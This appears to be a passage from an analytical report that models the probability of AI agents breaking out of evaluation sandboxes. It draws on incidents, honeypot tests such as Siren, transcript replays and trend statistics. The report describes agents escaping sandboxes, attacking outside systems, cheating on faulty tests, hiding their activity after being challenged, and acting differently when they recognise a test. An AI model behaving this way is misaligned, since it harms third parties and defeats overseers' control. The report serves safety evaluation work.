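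Improving one filter does not necessarily improve the combination. Extra rules for cloud services reduced the rule filter's own misses by 20%, but caught nothing that stacks of three judges had let through. The apparent independence of rules and judges may also disappear if an agent adapts its actions to get past the filters, which nobody did in this test. An agent that learned the rules could write actions that matched none of them.

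In OpenAI's incident, one service, Artifactory, weakened several protections. Raftari notes that it was the agents' route to software packages, a target for gaining privileges and a shared memory. An event tree with separate branches for network isolation, access control and communication between runs would have treated these as three separate obstacles, although all three depended on Artifactory.

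### Agents that share what they find

The bounds for dependent runs also apply to groups of agents. If *N* agents each escape with probability F(K), the chance of at least one escape lies between F(K) and the smaller of 1 and N × F(K). With the 1% hazards from the first example, ten agents with ten attempts each would each have a 9.1% chance of escaping. The chance of at least one escape would be 62% if their runs were independent, and could be anywhere from 9.1% to 91% if they were dependent. A single agent with 100 attempts would have a 43% chance, because its run would end if it completed the task, whereas in the group the other nine agents continue when one completes the task. Bouke therefore warns against treating a group as a single agent with a larger budget.

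The bounds hold for any pattern of dependence, but only if F(K) is correct for each agent. If the evaluator measured F(K) on agents working alone, and shared discoveries make escapes easier, the true probability could exceed the upper bound. Wijk and colleagues report that the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents on the message board were running in separate sandboxes, so putting agents in separate sandboxes does not guarantee that they work alone.

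*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured how much one agent's behaviour can change another's. The agents worked on programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. In networks of 256 agents, each could see the code of six neighbours. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. In smaller teams, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

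Cheating on a test is a much smaller step than attacking a company, so these percentages should not be used as escape probabilities. The effect also varied by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that saw one still cheated. A near miss in which an escape attempt is blocked could similarly make other agents that see it more likely to try. Shared information can also make attempts less likely. In the networks, when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% when the honest agents stayed silent.

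## Using designed tests to estimate what agents do at a weak boundary

A chain model needs the probability that an agent goes out of bounds once it meets a weak barrier. The incident record can't supply this figure, because nobody knows how many runs met one. Evaluators can avoid the problem by weakening a barrier themselves, so that every run in the test is at risk. If *w* is the share of real runs with a usable weakness, and *q* is the chance that an agent goes through it, then

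failure rate per run = w × q

A designed test estimates *q* but gives no information about *w*.

### Siren

In November 2026 Anthropic published a test of this kind, called Siren. It gives agents routine tasks in intentionally weakened sandboxes, with something outside that would help them finish (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*). *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports the details. Siren has 26 sandboxes, and the bait is a credential, a file or a simulated internet service. The prompts never permit the agent to leave, but they add pressure, such as a deadline or a warning about the consequences of failure. The combinations make more than 1,700 fixed scenarios, the same for every model. Anthropic ran six models on them without its product safeguards.

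*Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) describes the three outcomes that Siren separates: reaching outside the sandbox (failed attempts count), using what is found there, and using it without any reasonable authorisation, which Anthropic calls misaligned use. The four newest models (Mythos 5.2 and the three Claude 5.5 models) reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but their rate of misaligned use was 0.6% to 1.6%. Misaligned use was 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5.

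Neither rate matches the containment failure rate exactly. The rate of reaching outside is too high because it includes attempts that had no effect. The rate of misaligned use is probably too low because it leaves out crossings caused by an honest misreading of the task, which count as failures under the definition used here. The middle outcome is the closest match. In a separate Anthropic test with over 1,800 scenarios, Mythos 5 used outside material 39% of the time, compared with 3.1% to 5.1% for three of the newest models.

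If Anthropic ran each Siren scenario once, a rate of 0.6% means about ten cases of misaligned use, and the exact 95% interval for the rate is roughly 0.3% to 1.1%. That interval applies to these 26 sandboxes, and the uncertainty is larger for a sandbox of a new design because scenarios that share a sandbox probably have similar results.

Small changes to the setup had large effects on how often agents reached outside, according to Faisal:

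| Change | Effect on reaching outside |
|---|---|
| Name the type of sandbox and list six rules about its boundary | 68% to 96% lower |
| Remove text that gives the agent broad authority or tells it to search thoroughly | 23 to 26 percentage points lower in five of six models |
| Add a tool for reporting weaknesses | 7 to 33 points lower |
| Remove deadlines and cost warnings | At most 6 points either way |
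| Combine the rules, the reporting tool and an automatic check on each action | Falls to between 0% and 3.7% |

One of the six rules told the agent to stop and say so when the task needed something it had not been given. With all three measures combined, five of the six models had no misaligned use. By the rule of three, 1,700 clean scenarios put the rate below about 0.18%.

These results mean that *q* depends on both the agent and its instructions, so an operator can't look it up by model alone. The prompts in Anthropic's four real incidents did not state which systems were in scope, which suggests that *q* was higher in those incidents than it needed to be. Faisal reports Anthropic's warning that Siren measures behaviour under pressure, not how often agents escape in real use.

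### Recreating the incidents

Siren's tasks are ordinary software work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) instead uses simulations that copy features of the summer's real failures. One is a capture-the-flag task whose only solution lies outside the stated scope. An AI auditor simulates the surrounding world and tries to draw out bad behaviour. The researchers counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Another set of scenarios consists of coding tasks, unrelated to hacking, that an agent can finish only by probing or breaking its sandbox.

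| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking task | Attempted sandbox escape in coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |

With 150 runs, the exact interval for Mythos 5 on the hacking task is about 75% to 88%, so chance cannot explain its difference from the other models. The difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 could easily be due to chance.

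The two columns show how much *q* depends on the situation. Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate on the coding tasks but a middling rate on the hacking task. Mythos 5.1 never attempted to escape in the coding tasks, but it took severely harmful actions in a third of the hacking runs and had a 12.7% rate of misaligned use in Siren. An analyst with only one of these tests could conclude that Mythos 5.1 was safe or quite dangerous, depending on the test.

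In a third simulation, a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face, none of the eight production models attacked. A variant of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat on tasks attacked in 38% of runs. The exploits were simple by design, so the simulation tested willingness to attack rather than skill.

The simulated rates are also higher than the one real rate available. Mythos 5 failed in 21% of its runs in AISI's test, about a quarter of its rate in the simulated hacking task. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because the simulated task was always impossible and the auditor was trying to cause a failure. Anthropic says the absolute simulated rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce.

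### Replaying real transcripts

Researchers can also start from a real incident. They cut off its transcript at a chosen point, let the model continue from there many times, and count how often each outcome occurs. This technique, called resampling, estimates how much of the original outcome was due to chance.

In the clearest case, Anthropic's internal research model broke into a company's application, then recognised that the company was real and stopped. When the researchers replayed the transcript from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays. Like a precursor score, this resampling gives the chance that the event would have gone further, which here is 94.5% over the next ten actions.

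The model's chance of continuing beyond that point depends on an assumption. If it had a new 5.5% chance of stopping in each further ten actions, it would have had a 57% chance of continuing for 100 actions and a 6% chance of continuing for 500. If instead the replays differed in some lasting way, so that a model that didn't stop early never would, the chance would stay near 94.5% however long the run lasted. Anthropic considers both possibilities and is unsure which is closer to the truth.

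Researchers can also edit the transcript before replaying it, which shows how a safeguard would have changed the probabilities. When they told the research model that it could abandon a broken task without penalty, in every replay it did so within four turns of losing its target. In the Mythos 5 incident, they inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model never stopped without the reminder. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three turns since. If Siren's tasks are much shorter than a ten-hour run, a rule given at the start of such a run may therefore be weaker than Siren's results suggest.

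Replays are less useful for predicting how a different model would behave. Opus 5 declined to continue in every replay from the key decision in the Mythos 5 transcript, but almost never declined at the corresponding point in the research model's transcript. In both cases it started partway through another model's work, and the researchers sampled only its next turn. Opus 5 might never have reached either point on its own.

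### Forecasting behaviour too rare to see

Tests with 150 or 1,700 runs can measure rates of a few percent. Operators may also care about situations that lead to failure once in a million runs, and a test of that size will probably not include one.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* extrapolates from the riskiest cases in a small sample. Each prompt has an elicitation probability *p*, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour on one try. Most prompts have a tiny *p*, and a larger sample will include riskier ones. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and heatwaves, suggests how fast the largest *p* should grow with the number of prompts *n*:

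−ln(largest p) ≈ C × n^(−k)

An evaluator fits *C* and *k* to the riskiest prompts in the test, then puts in the number of prompts expected in deployment. Suppose the riskiest of 100 test scenarios fails once in a million tries and the riskiest of 1,000 fails once in 10,000. The left side of the formula falls by a third with each tenfold increase in *n*, so the forecast continues like this:

| Scenarios | Failure probability of the riskiest | |
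|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

An evaluator who ran each of the 1,000 scenarios once would almost certainly see no failures, yet the forecast includes a scenario that fails one time in 15.

The forecast is sensitive to the fit. If the left side fell by a quarter each time instead of a third, the last row would be 1 in 49. The shape of the curve matters even more. The paper compared this method with one that assumes a log-normal distribution. The log-normal method moderately underestimated the most extreme prompts, which made it severely underestimate how often dangerous prompts would occur.

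The method is hard to apply to containment because of two assumptions. It assumes that the test prompts are a random sample of those in deployment, which the scenarios in Siren are not. It also assumes that evaluators can accurately measure very small probabilities. They can calculate these for a fixed phrase, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. But an escape can happen in countless ways over thousands of actions, so evaluators would have to estimate its probability from repeated runs, and measuring a probability of one in a million would take millions of runs.

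*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the non-profit research group Alignment Research Center, proposes using a neural network's internal workings to calculate the probability of a catastrophic output, without having to find an input that causes one. In the simplest version, the analyst describes the possible inputs by an average and a spread, works out how each layer of the network would transform them, and calculates the probability that the final layer produces a catastrophic output.

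In the center's illustration, an action counts as catastrophic only if 20 internal features are all strongly active. If each is active for one input in 100, and they are independent, the probability of a catastrophic action is (1/100)^20, or 10^−40. But multiplying probabilities this way fails for sandbox barriers, and it could fail here too. If one cause activated all 20 features for one input in a million, the true probability would be at least one in a million.

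The proposal also assumes a detector that recognises nearly every catastrophe, which the center does not know how to build. In the center's experiments, the approach had not beaten importance sampling, an older technique that draws risky inputs more often and then corrects for the oversampling. The approach cannot yet produce a usable estimate for an agent in a sandbox.

### Models that recognise a test

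A low rate in a test may mean only that the model recognized it was being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic's audits. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity to judge whether awareness of being tested had shaped one of its choices. They found this in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three slightly older models. Models do not always reveal such suspicions in their written reasoning. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, suspected a test without saying so in about 29% of transcripts.

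Recognition of the test could plausibly explain some of the improvement in Siren, but probably not all of it. To explain the whole fall from 25.8% to 1.6%, recognition would need to have prevented about 94% of the misaligned use. Suppose that recognition was as common in Siren as in the audits, that it always prevented misuse, and that it was no more common in scenarios where a model would otherwise have misbehaved. The 1.6% would then come from the 57% of scenarios without recognition, and the corrected rate would be 2.8%. The last assumption is the weakest, because a credential just outside a broken sandbox may be what makes a model suspicious.

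It is also not clear that models behave better when they recognize a test. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic does not report the direction or size of the effect. In the simulated hacking task, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so a more convincing simulation might have produced fewer of them.

There is evidence against dismissing those harmful runs for the same reason. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model noted that its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. It still went on acting outside its sandbox about 45% of the time in both cases. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped that line of attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation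 of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that in AISI's own simulations Mythos 5 often attacked even where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. They recommend treating misbehaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning calls the situation simulated.

This objection therefore casts less doubt on high rates than on low ones. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether newer models behave better because of their training or because they notice the test.

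The objection also matters less when the goal is to estimate the failure rate of future evaluations, because a test that the model recognises still provides the right conditions. Most of the 2026 failures happened during evaluations, and in Anthropic's incidents the prompts had told the agents that they were in an exercise. The bias is most serious for deployment, where customers give the agent real work.

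### Temptation and the missing frequency

Evaluators choose scenarios that are likely to produce failures, because they learn little from a test in which nothing happens. Anthropic also advises caution about rates from searches for failures, because researchers often adjust a scenario until one model fails, and a different model may do better only because nobody adjusted the scenario for it. Siren partly avoids this problem by giving every model the same fixed scenarios. Comparisons within Siren, such as the effect of adding six rules, are therefore more trustworthy than its rates.

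The July review gives a rough idea of how far off the rates could be. If agents in those 141,006 runs had failed as often as Mythos 5 did in Siren, six failed runs would imply that only about 23 runs offered a similar weakness and temptation. That is possible, but thousands of runs may instead have had a live connection that most agents ignored. The comparison can't show which is right, because the runs involved several models and the review looked for serious break-ins.

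Designed tests can also miss the conditions under which an agent fails. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that had no solution in scope and gave mixed signs of whether the environment was real. Its pre-release tests gave no indication of misbehaviour this severe.

We cannot use these tests to estimate *w*, the share of real runs with a usable weakness, however much we refine them. Weaknesses do exist outside the laboratory. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that a security company found a flaw in a widely used commercial sandbox in October. But one flaw is not enough to estimate a frequency, and whether a flaw is usable depends on the agent's skill. UK AISI's SandboxEscapeBench measures that skill with 18 escape scenarios, all inside a hardened virtual machine. It tests whether an agent can break out when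 asked to, whereas Siren tests whether an agent will break out without being asked.

With *q* at 1.6%, the failure rate would be 1 in 625 runs if one run in ten had a usable weakness, and 1 in 62,500 if one in a thousand did. Counts from sandbox inspections would narrow that range.

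## When capability rises faster than the data accumulate

An evaluator who collects runs for a year usually averages over several generations of models, and the next test may use a model not included in that average. When a failure rate is non-stationary, meaning that it changes over time, past failure counts don't describe the current rate, even if evaluators detected and reported every failure.

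### How far a past average can drift

The Poisson model extends easily to a changing rate. If λ(t) is the rate at time *t*, the expected number of failures between two dates is the area under λ(t) between them, and the actual number still follows a Poisson distribution with that mean. The analyst has to choose a shape for λ(t). If the rate follows AI capability, an obvious choice is exponential growth:

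λ(t) = λ₀ × 2^(t/D)

Here λ₀ is today's rate, *t* is in months and *D* is the doubling time. Suppose the rate doubles every four months and agents complete the same number of runs each month. The average rate over the past year is then

λ₀ × [4 / (12 × ln 2)] × (1 − 2^(−12/4)) = 0.42 λ₀

Six months from now, the rate will be 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, times today's rate and 6.7 times the past year's average. If that average was one incident in 47,000 runs, an evaluator planning a test for six months from now should expect about one in 7,000.

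| How the rate changes | Past year's average, as a share of today's rate | Rate in six months ÷ past year's average |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 4 months | 42% | 6.7 |
| Doubles every 4.7 months | 47% | 5.2 |
| Doubles every 8 months | 62% | 2.7 |
| Stays constant | 100% | 1.0 |
| Halves every 4 months | 337% | 0.1 |

The forecasts in the first and last rows differ by a factor of 64, even though both use the same yearly average. The exact interval for three incidents spans only a factor of 14, so not knowing the trend can matter more than having so few incidents.

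### What four incidents reveal about a trend

If the risk is constant, each of four incidents is equally likely to fall in either half of the year. Five of the 16 possible patterns put three or more in the later half, so chance alone would produce an apparent rise in risk 31% of the time. All four would fall in the later half 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

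If the rate doubled every four months, there would be a 72% chance of three or more in the later half. That is only 2.3 times the chance under constant risk, so an analyst who initially thought doubling and constant risk equally likely would be 70% confident in doubling after seeing that result.

One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January and three from April onwards, which looks roughly like a rising rate. But Anthropic has not published how many cybersecurity runs it did each month. If it did three times as many from April to July as from January to March, a constant rate per run would produce the same pattern.

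### Growth models for products that improve

Engineers have standard models for changing failure rates, but they designed most of them for products that get better. In the 1960s James Duane, an engineer at General Electric, noticed that failure rates during development tended to fall along a straight line when he plotted them against operating time on logarithmic scales. Larry Crow later turned this into a statistical model at the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA). In the Crow-AMSAA model, the expected number of failures by time *t* is

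N(t) = k × t^β, so the rate at time t is k × β × t^(β − 1)

The rate falls if β is below 1, stays constant if it equals 1 and rises if it is above 1. After *n* failures at times t₁ to tₙ in a record of length *T*, the estimate is

β = n / [ln(T/t₁) + … + ln(T/tₙ)]

Suppose four incidents happen 5, 8, 10 and 11 months into a year. The natural logarithms of 12/5, 12/8, 12/10 and 12/11 add up to 1.55, and dividing 4 by that sum gives an estimated β of 2.6. The estimated current rate is therefore 2.6 times the year's average. The 95% interval for β runs from 0.7 to 5.7, which covers everything from a slowly falling rate to a steeply rising one.

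Adding the previous year, which had just as many runs and no recorded failures, raises the estimate of β to 6.1, with an interval from 1.7 to 13. The extra year is strong evidence of a rising rate, but only if somebody would have noticed a failure during it. Before the July incidents, Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

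Software engineers have their own growth models, which differ in what they assume about repairs:

- **Jelinski-Moranda (1972).** A program starts with *N* faults, each causing failures at the same rate φ. Programmers remove a fault completely whenever it causes a failure, so the rate after *i* fixes is φ(N − i).
- **Goel-Okumoto (1979).** The expected number of failures follows a smooth curve, a(1 − e^(−bt)), and levels off at a fixed total, *a*.
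- **Littlewood-Verrall (1973).** The failure rate after each fix is random. Fixes usually help, but one can make the program worse.

The Crow-AMSAA model makes no assumption about individual faults, only that the combined effect of all the fixes follows a smooth curve.

The first two software models assume that software starts with a fixed number of faults, which can only fall. For a sandbox, however, the number of usable weaknesses depends on the agent's skill. Suppose a sandbox has ten weaknesses that current agents can use, each causing a failure once in 10,000 runs. After engineers fix four, the rate falls from 10 to 6 per 10,000 runs, and the Jelinski-Moranda model predicts at most six more failures in total. Then a new agent arrives that can also use 20 weaknesses its predecessors could not, each with the same failure rate. The overall rate rises to 26 per 10,000 runs, although the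 engineers had fixed every weakness that had caused a failure.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that an internal model, instructed to post its results only to the company's Slack, instead followed a benchmark's public instructions and posted them on GitHub. To do so, it spent about an hour finding a way past the sandbox's restrictions. Earlier models had given up at that step, so their clean record had depended partly on their lack of persistence.

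A growth model is more reasonable for one AI model behind one set of barriers. After pausing access to the same internal model, OpenAI built new evaluations from the failures it had seen and found that improving the model's results on them also made it safer in use. On 20 July, OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of safeguards in the several weeks since it began restoring access. But that record covered limited internal use of one model, not evaluation runs like those behind the Hugging Face break-in.

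### Tying the rate to measured capability

An analyst can also let the rate depend on a measure of skill instead of the calendar. The best-known measure is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines by how long tasks take human experts. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours. METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's success rate as tasks get longer. If defeating a barrier would take an expert *H* hours and the agent's 50% horizon is *h*, a curve of this kind gives a boundary yield of

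b = 1 / [1 + (H/h)^γ]

where γ measures how steeply success falls with task length. For an agent whose 50% horizon is four times its 80% horizon, γ is 1. Against a barrier that would take an expert 40 hours, such an agent would get through 2.4% of the time with a one-hour horizon, 9.1% with four hours and 62% with 64 hours. The yield at first almost doubles with each doubling of the horizon, then levels off as it approaches 100%.

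This link applies mainly to barrier defeats. On an open path, the yield is already close to 1, so greater skill adds little to the yield, although it can make the resulting attack more harmful.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of hacking tasks that agents complete 80% of the time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends by a wide margin. If the failure rate grew in proportion to task length, shortening the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 would raise the rate forecast for six months from now from 2.7 to 5.2 times the past year's average.

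METR's results for software tasks show similar growth. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, which shortened its estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error as large as the normal variation between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With γ at 1, a low boundary yield would be wrong by about the same factor. Capability data are therefore a better guide to how fast a failure rate changes than to its level.

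A steady doubling time for AI time horizons may not produce steady growth in the failure rate. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

The tests are also running out of hard tasks. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the task set it was using in May 2026. AISI had only six hacking tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that METR was finding the capabilities relevant to AI research harder to measure. An analyst whose failure-rate estimate depends on a time horizon may lose that input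 when the most capable agents arrive.

Cyber ranges can show progress beyond that ceiling. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two Astra models solved a harder range, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The success rate against a particular barrier can therefore jump from almost zero to almost 100% between models, which a smooth exponential curve would miss.

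Progress may also be speeding up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check this finding. If hacking skill also improved twice as fast and the failure rate kept pace with it, a doubling time of 4.7 months would fall to 2.35 months. The failure rate six months ahead would then be 21 times the past year's average.

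Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks exaggerate what agents can do in real work. He compares time horizons extrapolated to METR's scale with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. This gap is probably smaller for sandbox escapes, which resemble a self-contained hacking puzzle more than a messy research project. But AISI cautions that its time horizons do not show how agents would perform against defended, real-world systems.

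### Forces that push the rate up and down

The failure rate also depends on how willing models are to use their skills, and newer models may be less willing, as their much lower rates of misaligned use in Siren suggest. That improvement may not continue steadily, because it depends on how developers train each model. When Anthropic froze changes to its training environments in April 2026, it flagged over 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. One poorly checked training run could undo several generations of progress, since the model that Anthropic deliberately trained to cheat also attacked outside systems in simulations.

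Developers are also repairing the barriers. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It has since added a classifier that blocks an escape attempt before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls and resumed most testing around 1 October.

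Repairs may not cover the area where the next failure happens. In early April, Anthropic's security team decided that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences and began a company-wide effort to catch up. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic says it overlooked evaluations in this work, especially those run by outside firms, where its incidents occurred.

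Runs are getting longer and more numerous, so agents have more chances to fail. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so an agent may be more likely to overstep late in a run than at the start.

Concealment affects how many failures are recorded more than how often they happen. One of the agents in AISI's test edited its earlier activity to look harmless when someone publicly challenged it. Developers could also accidentally teach models to hide their reasoning. Anthropic tries to avoid training on a model's written reasoning for this reason, but found that it had mistakenly done so in a fraction of its training runs. If that reasoning becomes less honest, monitors that read it will catch fewer failures.

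These influences multiply as long as the probabilities stay small. The following changes over one year are invented:

| Quantity | Change over the year |
|---|---|
| Steps per run | × 2 |
| Attempt probability per step | × 0.2 |
| Boundary yield | × 2 |
| **Failures per run** | **× 0.8** |
| Number of runs | × 3 |
| **Total failures** | **× 2.4** |
| Detection probability | × 0.5 |
| **Detected failures** | **× 1.2** |

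In this example, the failure rate per run falls slightly while total failures more than double and the number of detected failures barely changes. A developer, an insurer and a newspaper could each accurately describe a different trend.

### Giving old evidence less weight

One remedy is to discount old data. With a power prior, a method that Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen proposed in 2000, the analyst gives old data a weight δ between 0 and 1. If the prior is a gamma distribution, *x₀* failures in *t₀* old runs count as δx₀ failures in δt₀ runs. Suppose older models completed a million runs without a failure, and a new model then failed twice in 10,000 runs. With the Jeffreys prior, the posterior mean depends heavily on δ:

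| Weight on old runs (δ) | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 404,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 44,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 8,000 |
| 0 | 1 in 4,000 |

Giving the earlier runs full weight is hard to defend here. If the rate had never changed, the chance that both failures would fall in the last 10,000 of 1,010,000 runs would be about 1 in 10,000. But the data are not enough to determine whether δ should be 0.1 or 0.01, so the analyst needs to justify the choice by how much the models and barriers have changed.

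An analyst can also give runs steadily less weight as they age, but this limits how low a failure rate clean runs can support. If the weight halves every four months, a record of any length counts as at most 5.8 months of runs at the current pace. With 10,000 clean runs a month, the upper bound from the rule of three could never fall below about 1 in 19,000. Supporting a claim that the rate is at most 1 in a million would take about 520,000 clean runs every month, indefinitely.

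Discounting older data removes little of the bias from a rising rate. If the rate doubles every four months and the weights halve every four months, the weighted average is 50% of today's rate, compared with 42% for the plain yearly average. Halving the weights every month raises the average to 80% of today's rate, but leaves only about six weeks' worth of data. An analyst who has good evidence of the trend does better to model it and keep the old data.

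### Change points and model generations

When a repair or a new model arrives on a known date, the analyst can treat it as a change point and estimate the rate separately before and after it. Anthropic's and AISI's pauses are natural candidates. Anthropic had three incidents in 141,006 runs before its repairs, so it would need about 242,000 runs without an incident afterwards to show at 95% confidence that the rate has fallen. AISI had 10 failures in 122 runs and would need more than about 42 runs without a failure. That figure assumes that the earlier failures were independent, which they were not, and that the mix of models stayed the same. If an organisation changes its models and its barriers at the same time, the comparison will not show which change helped.

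Estimating a separate rate for each AI model avoids mixing generations but leaves very little data for each estimate. Anthropic's three July incidents involved three different models, and the upper end of the exact interval for a single incident is 220 times the lower end. A hierarchical model is a compromise that gives each generation its own rate but assumes the rates come from a common distribution. The fewer runs a generation has, the more its estimate depends on data from the other generations.

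An estimate should also identify the exact version of the model tested, because versions that share a name can differ in capability. A newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both of AISI's original cyber ranges.

### Expiry dates

An estimate can have an expiry date based on how large an error its users can accept. If the rate doubles every four months, an average over the past year is already 2.4 times too low on the day it is calculated. A user who can accept a threefold error can rely on it for about six weeks, but it is already out of date for a user who can accept only a twofold error. A new checkpoint, a longer limit on runs or a change to the sandbox should also end the estimate early. A jump in a capability score could do the same, but a calendar date is still necessary because scores on a test that agents have already mastered will not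 show further progress.

AISI's incident shows what can happen without such a date. The institute had accepted the risk of open internet access when it tested earlier generations of models. AISI admits that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". The institute already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. Its staff must now justify internet access instead of granting it by default.

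## From the record to a probability per evaluation and per deployment

An evaluator about to run a cybersecurity test with safeguards off needs to estimate the probability of a containment failure in that test, even from a sparse record. The natural starting point is Anthropic's July review, which found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or one per 47,002. Chance, missed incidents and rising capability each widen the range around that figure.

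### A combined estimate for a cybersecurity test

The table applies the three corrections in order, using the limits worked out in earlier sections:

| Step | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact 95% interval for three incidents | 1 in 228,000 | 1 in 16,100 | 14 |
| The searches found 47% to 100% of incidents | 1 in 228,000 | 1 in 7,600 | 30 |
| The rate is now 1 to 6.7 times its past average | 1 in 228,000 | 1 in 1,100 | 200 |

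The upper bound combines the worst value of every input:

(8.77 ÷ 0.47 × 6.7) / 141,006 = 125 / 141,006, or about 1 in 1,100

The lower bound does not change after the first step, because the most favourable assumptions are that the searches missed nothing and the rate has not risen. For a campaign of 1,000 independent runs, the chance of at least one incident would be between 0.4% and 59%.

These bounds are not a 95% interval, because only the range from the first step is one. The recall figure is a one-sided limit, and the growth factor is a range of scenarios with no probabilities attached. The three inputs would also rarely all be at their worst together. If each range were a 95% interval for an independent quantity, roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the combined 95% interval would run only from about 1 in 86,000 to 1 in 3,000. That narrower interval would also be hard to defend,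 because it ignores any error in the number of runs and the fact that the incidents shared a cause.

The small count widens the range most, by a factor of 14, compared with 6.7 for growth and 2.1 for recall. But the range for the growth factor starts at 1, which rules out any fall in the rate. If the rate might be halving every four months, the lower bound would drop to about 1 in 2.2 million, and the trend would become the largest source of uncertainty.

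### Splitting the estimate into two parts

The combined estimate averages over runs that were online by mistake and runs that may have been sealed. An evaluator who knows which kind of environment they have should not use the average. It is better to estimate the two parts separately:

failure rate per run = (probability that a path is open) × (probability of harmful action given an open path)

The six failed runs in the July review determine only the product, 1 in 23,500. For illustration, assume that 1% of runs had the misconfiguration that Anthropic later found, that another 0.02% had an open path nobody has found yet, and that agents attack a real system in one of every 235 runs with an open path. Closing the known paths then has this effect:

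| Situation | Runs with an open path | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before repairs | 1.02% | 1 in 23,000 |
| 90% of known paths closed | 0.12% | 1 in 196,000 |
| All known paths closed | 0.02% | 1 in 1.2 million |
| All known paths closed, but new agents can use ten times as many undiscovered ones | 0.20% | 1 in 118,000 |

Once the repairs are complete, the failure rate depends entirely on the remaining paths, which may not have caused anything in the record. The three incidents are therefore weak evidence about the failure rate of a repaired environment.

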